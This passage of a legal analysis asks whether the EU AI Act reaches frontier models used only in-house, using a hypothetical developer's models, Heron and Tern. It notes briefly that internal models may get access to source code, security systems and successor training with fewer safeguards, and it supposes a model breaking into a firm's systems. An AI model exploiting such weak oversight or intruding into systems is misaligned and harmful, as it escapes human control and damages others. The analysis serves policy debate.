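Finally, suppose Brightwater decides not to sell Heron but lets 300 engineers, 40 of them in Dublin, use it every day. Heron writes code for the company's products and helps train its next model. On Pistillo's reading, the Act applies because Brightwater has put a system into service for its own use in the EU, and the model inside it counts as being on the market. The testing exclusion no longer applies, and the work is too commercial for the exclusion for science.

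This reading seems more persuasive than the alternative, but the Act might still not apply, depending on where the system and its output are used. If Brightwater gave access only to its engineers in California, it would not be supplying the system for use in the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems if their output is used in the EU, and that provision could apply if the Dublin office worked with code that Heron generated. A company that kept both the model and its output away from its European staff would have a good chance of staying outside the Act.

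### Why internal use matters

Pistillo points out that the models a company keeps in-house are often its most capable, and the company may never release some of them. Pistillo cites METR's finding from early 2026 that the leading internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.

If the Act covers only released models, a company that considers a model too dangerous to sell could use it internally and have fewer duties than a company selling a weaker one. In the interview that Inside IT covered, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A company that followed this advice might still use the model internally, where the Commission's powers are least certain.

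The risks of internal use also differ from those of public release. Outsiders cannot misuse a model that only staff can use, but staff may give it access to source code, security systems and the training of its successors, and may run it with fewer safeguards than the public version. Developers have used models internally for years. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

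California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The AI Act has no equally clear provision, so a company could have a clear duty in California for a model whose status in the EU is disputed.

There are reasons to keep some research outside the law. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they may run fewer such tests if each one creates a legal risk. They may also disclose less. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, which they might not have done if they had expected a fine. The EU's claim to regulate an experiment in California is also weak when nobody in Europe uses the model or is harmed by it.

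These reasons are much weaker for a model that hundreds of employees use every day, because such use is no longer an experiment and the duties in Article 55 would not prevent it.

### What would settle the question

Opening formal proceedings would only start a case and would not settle the law. A decision that a company had infringed the Act would show how the Commission reads the exclusions, but it would bind only that company, which could challenge it in court. The Commission could avoid the hardest questions by choosing a case about a released model. It could also accept a binding commitment from the company, such as stricter isolation during tests, and close the case without deciding whether the Act had applied.

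The Commission's power to fine model providers began only on 2 August 2026, so a company could also object to a penalty for a test that ended in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on a failure that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that the company had still not corrected.

New guidelines would be quicker. The Commission could state that daily use by staff in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, and specify when testing ends and use begins. For example, it could treat a model as in use once employees outside the testing team rely on it for ordinary work. Companies would then know what the AI Office expects, though a court could interpret the Act differently.

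Only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act's current text. It could do so if a company challenged a decision or if a national court referred a question to it, perhaps in a damages claim by a firm whose systems a model had broken into. Either route could take years. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding internal use to Article 2, but another amendment would also take time.

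The G7 code does not exclude research or in-house use, so it has no comparable gap and covers Heron and Tern in all three situations. It asks developers to test models in secure environments throughout their lifecycle, particularly before release. However, the code is voluntary, and its provisions on monitoring for incidents cover the period after release.
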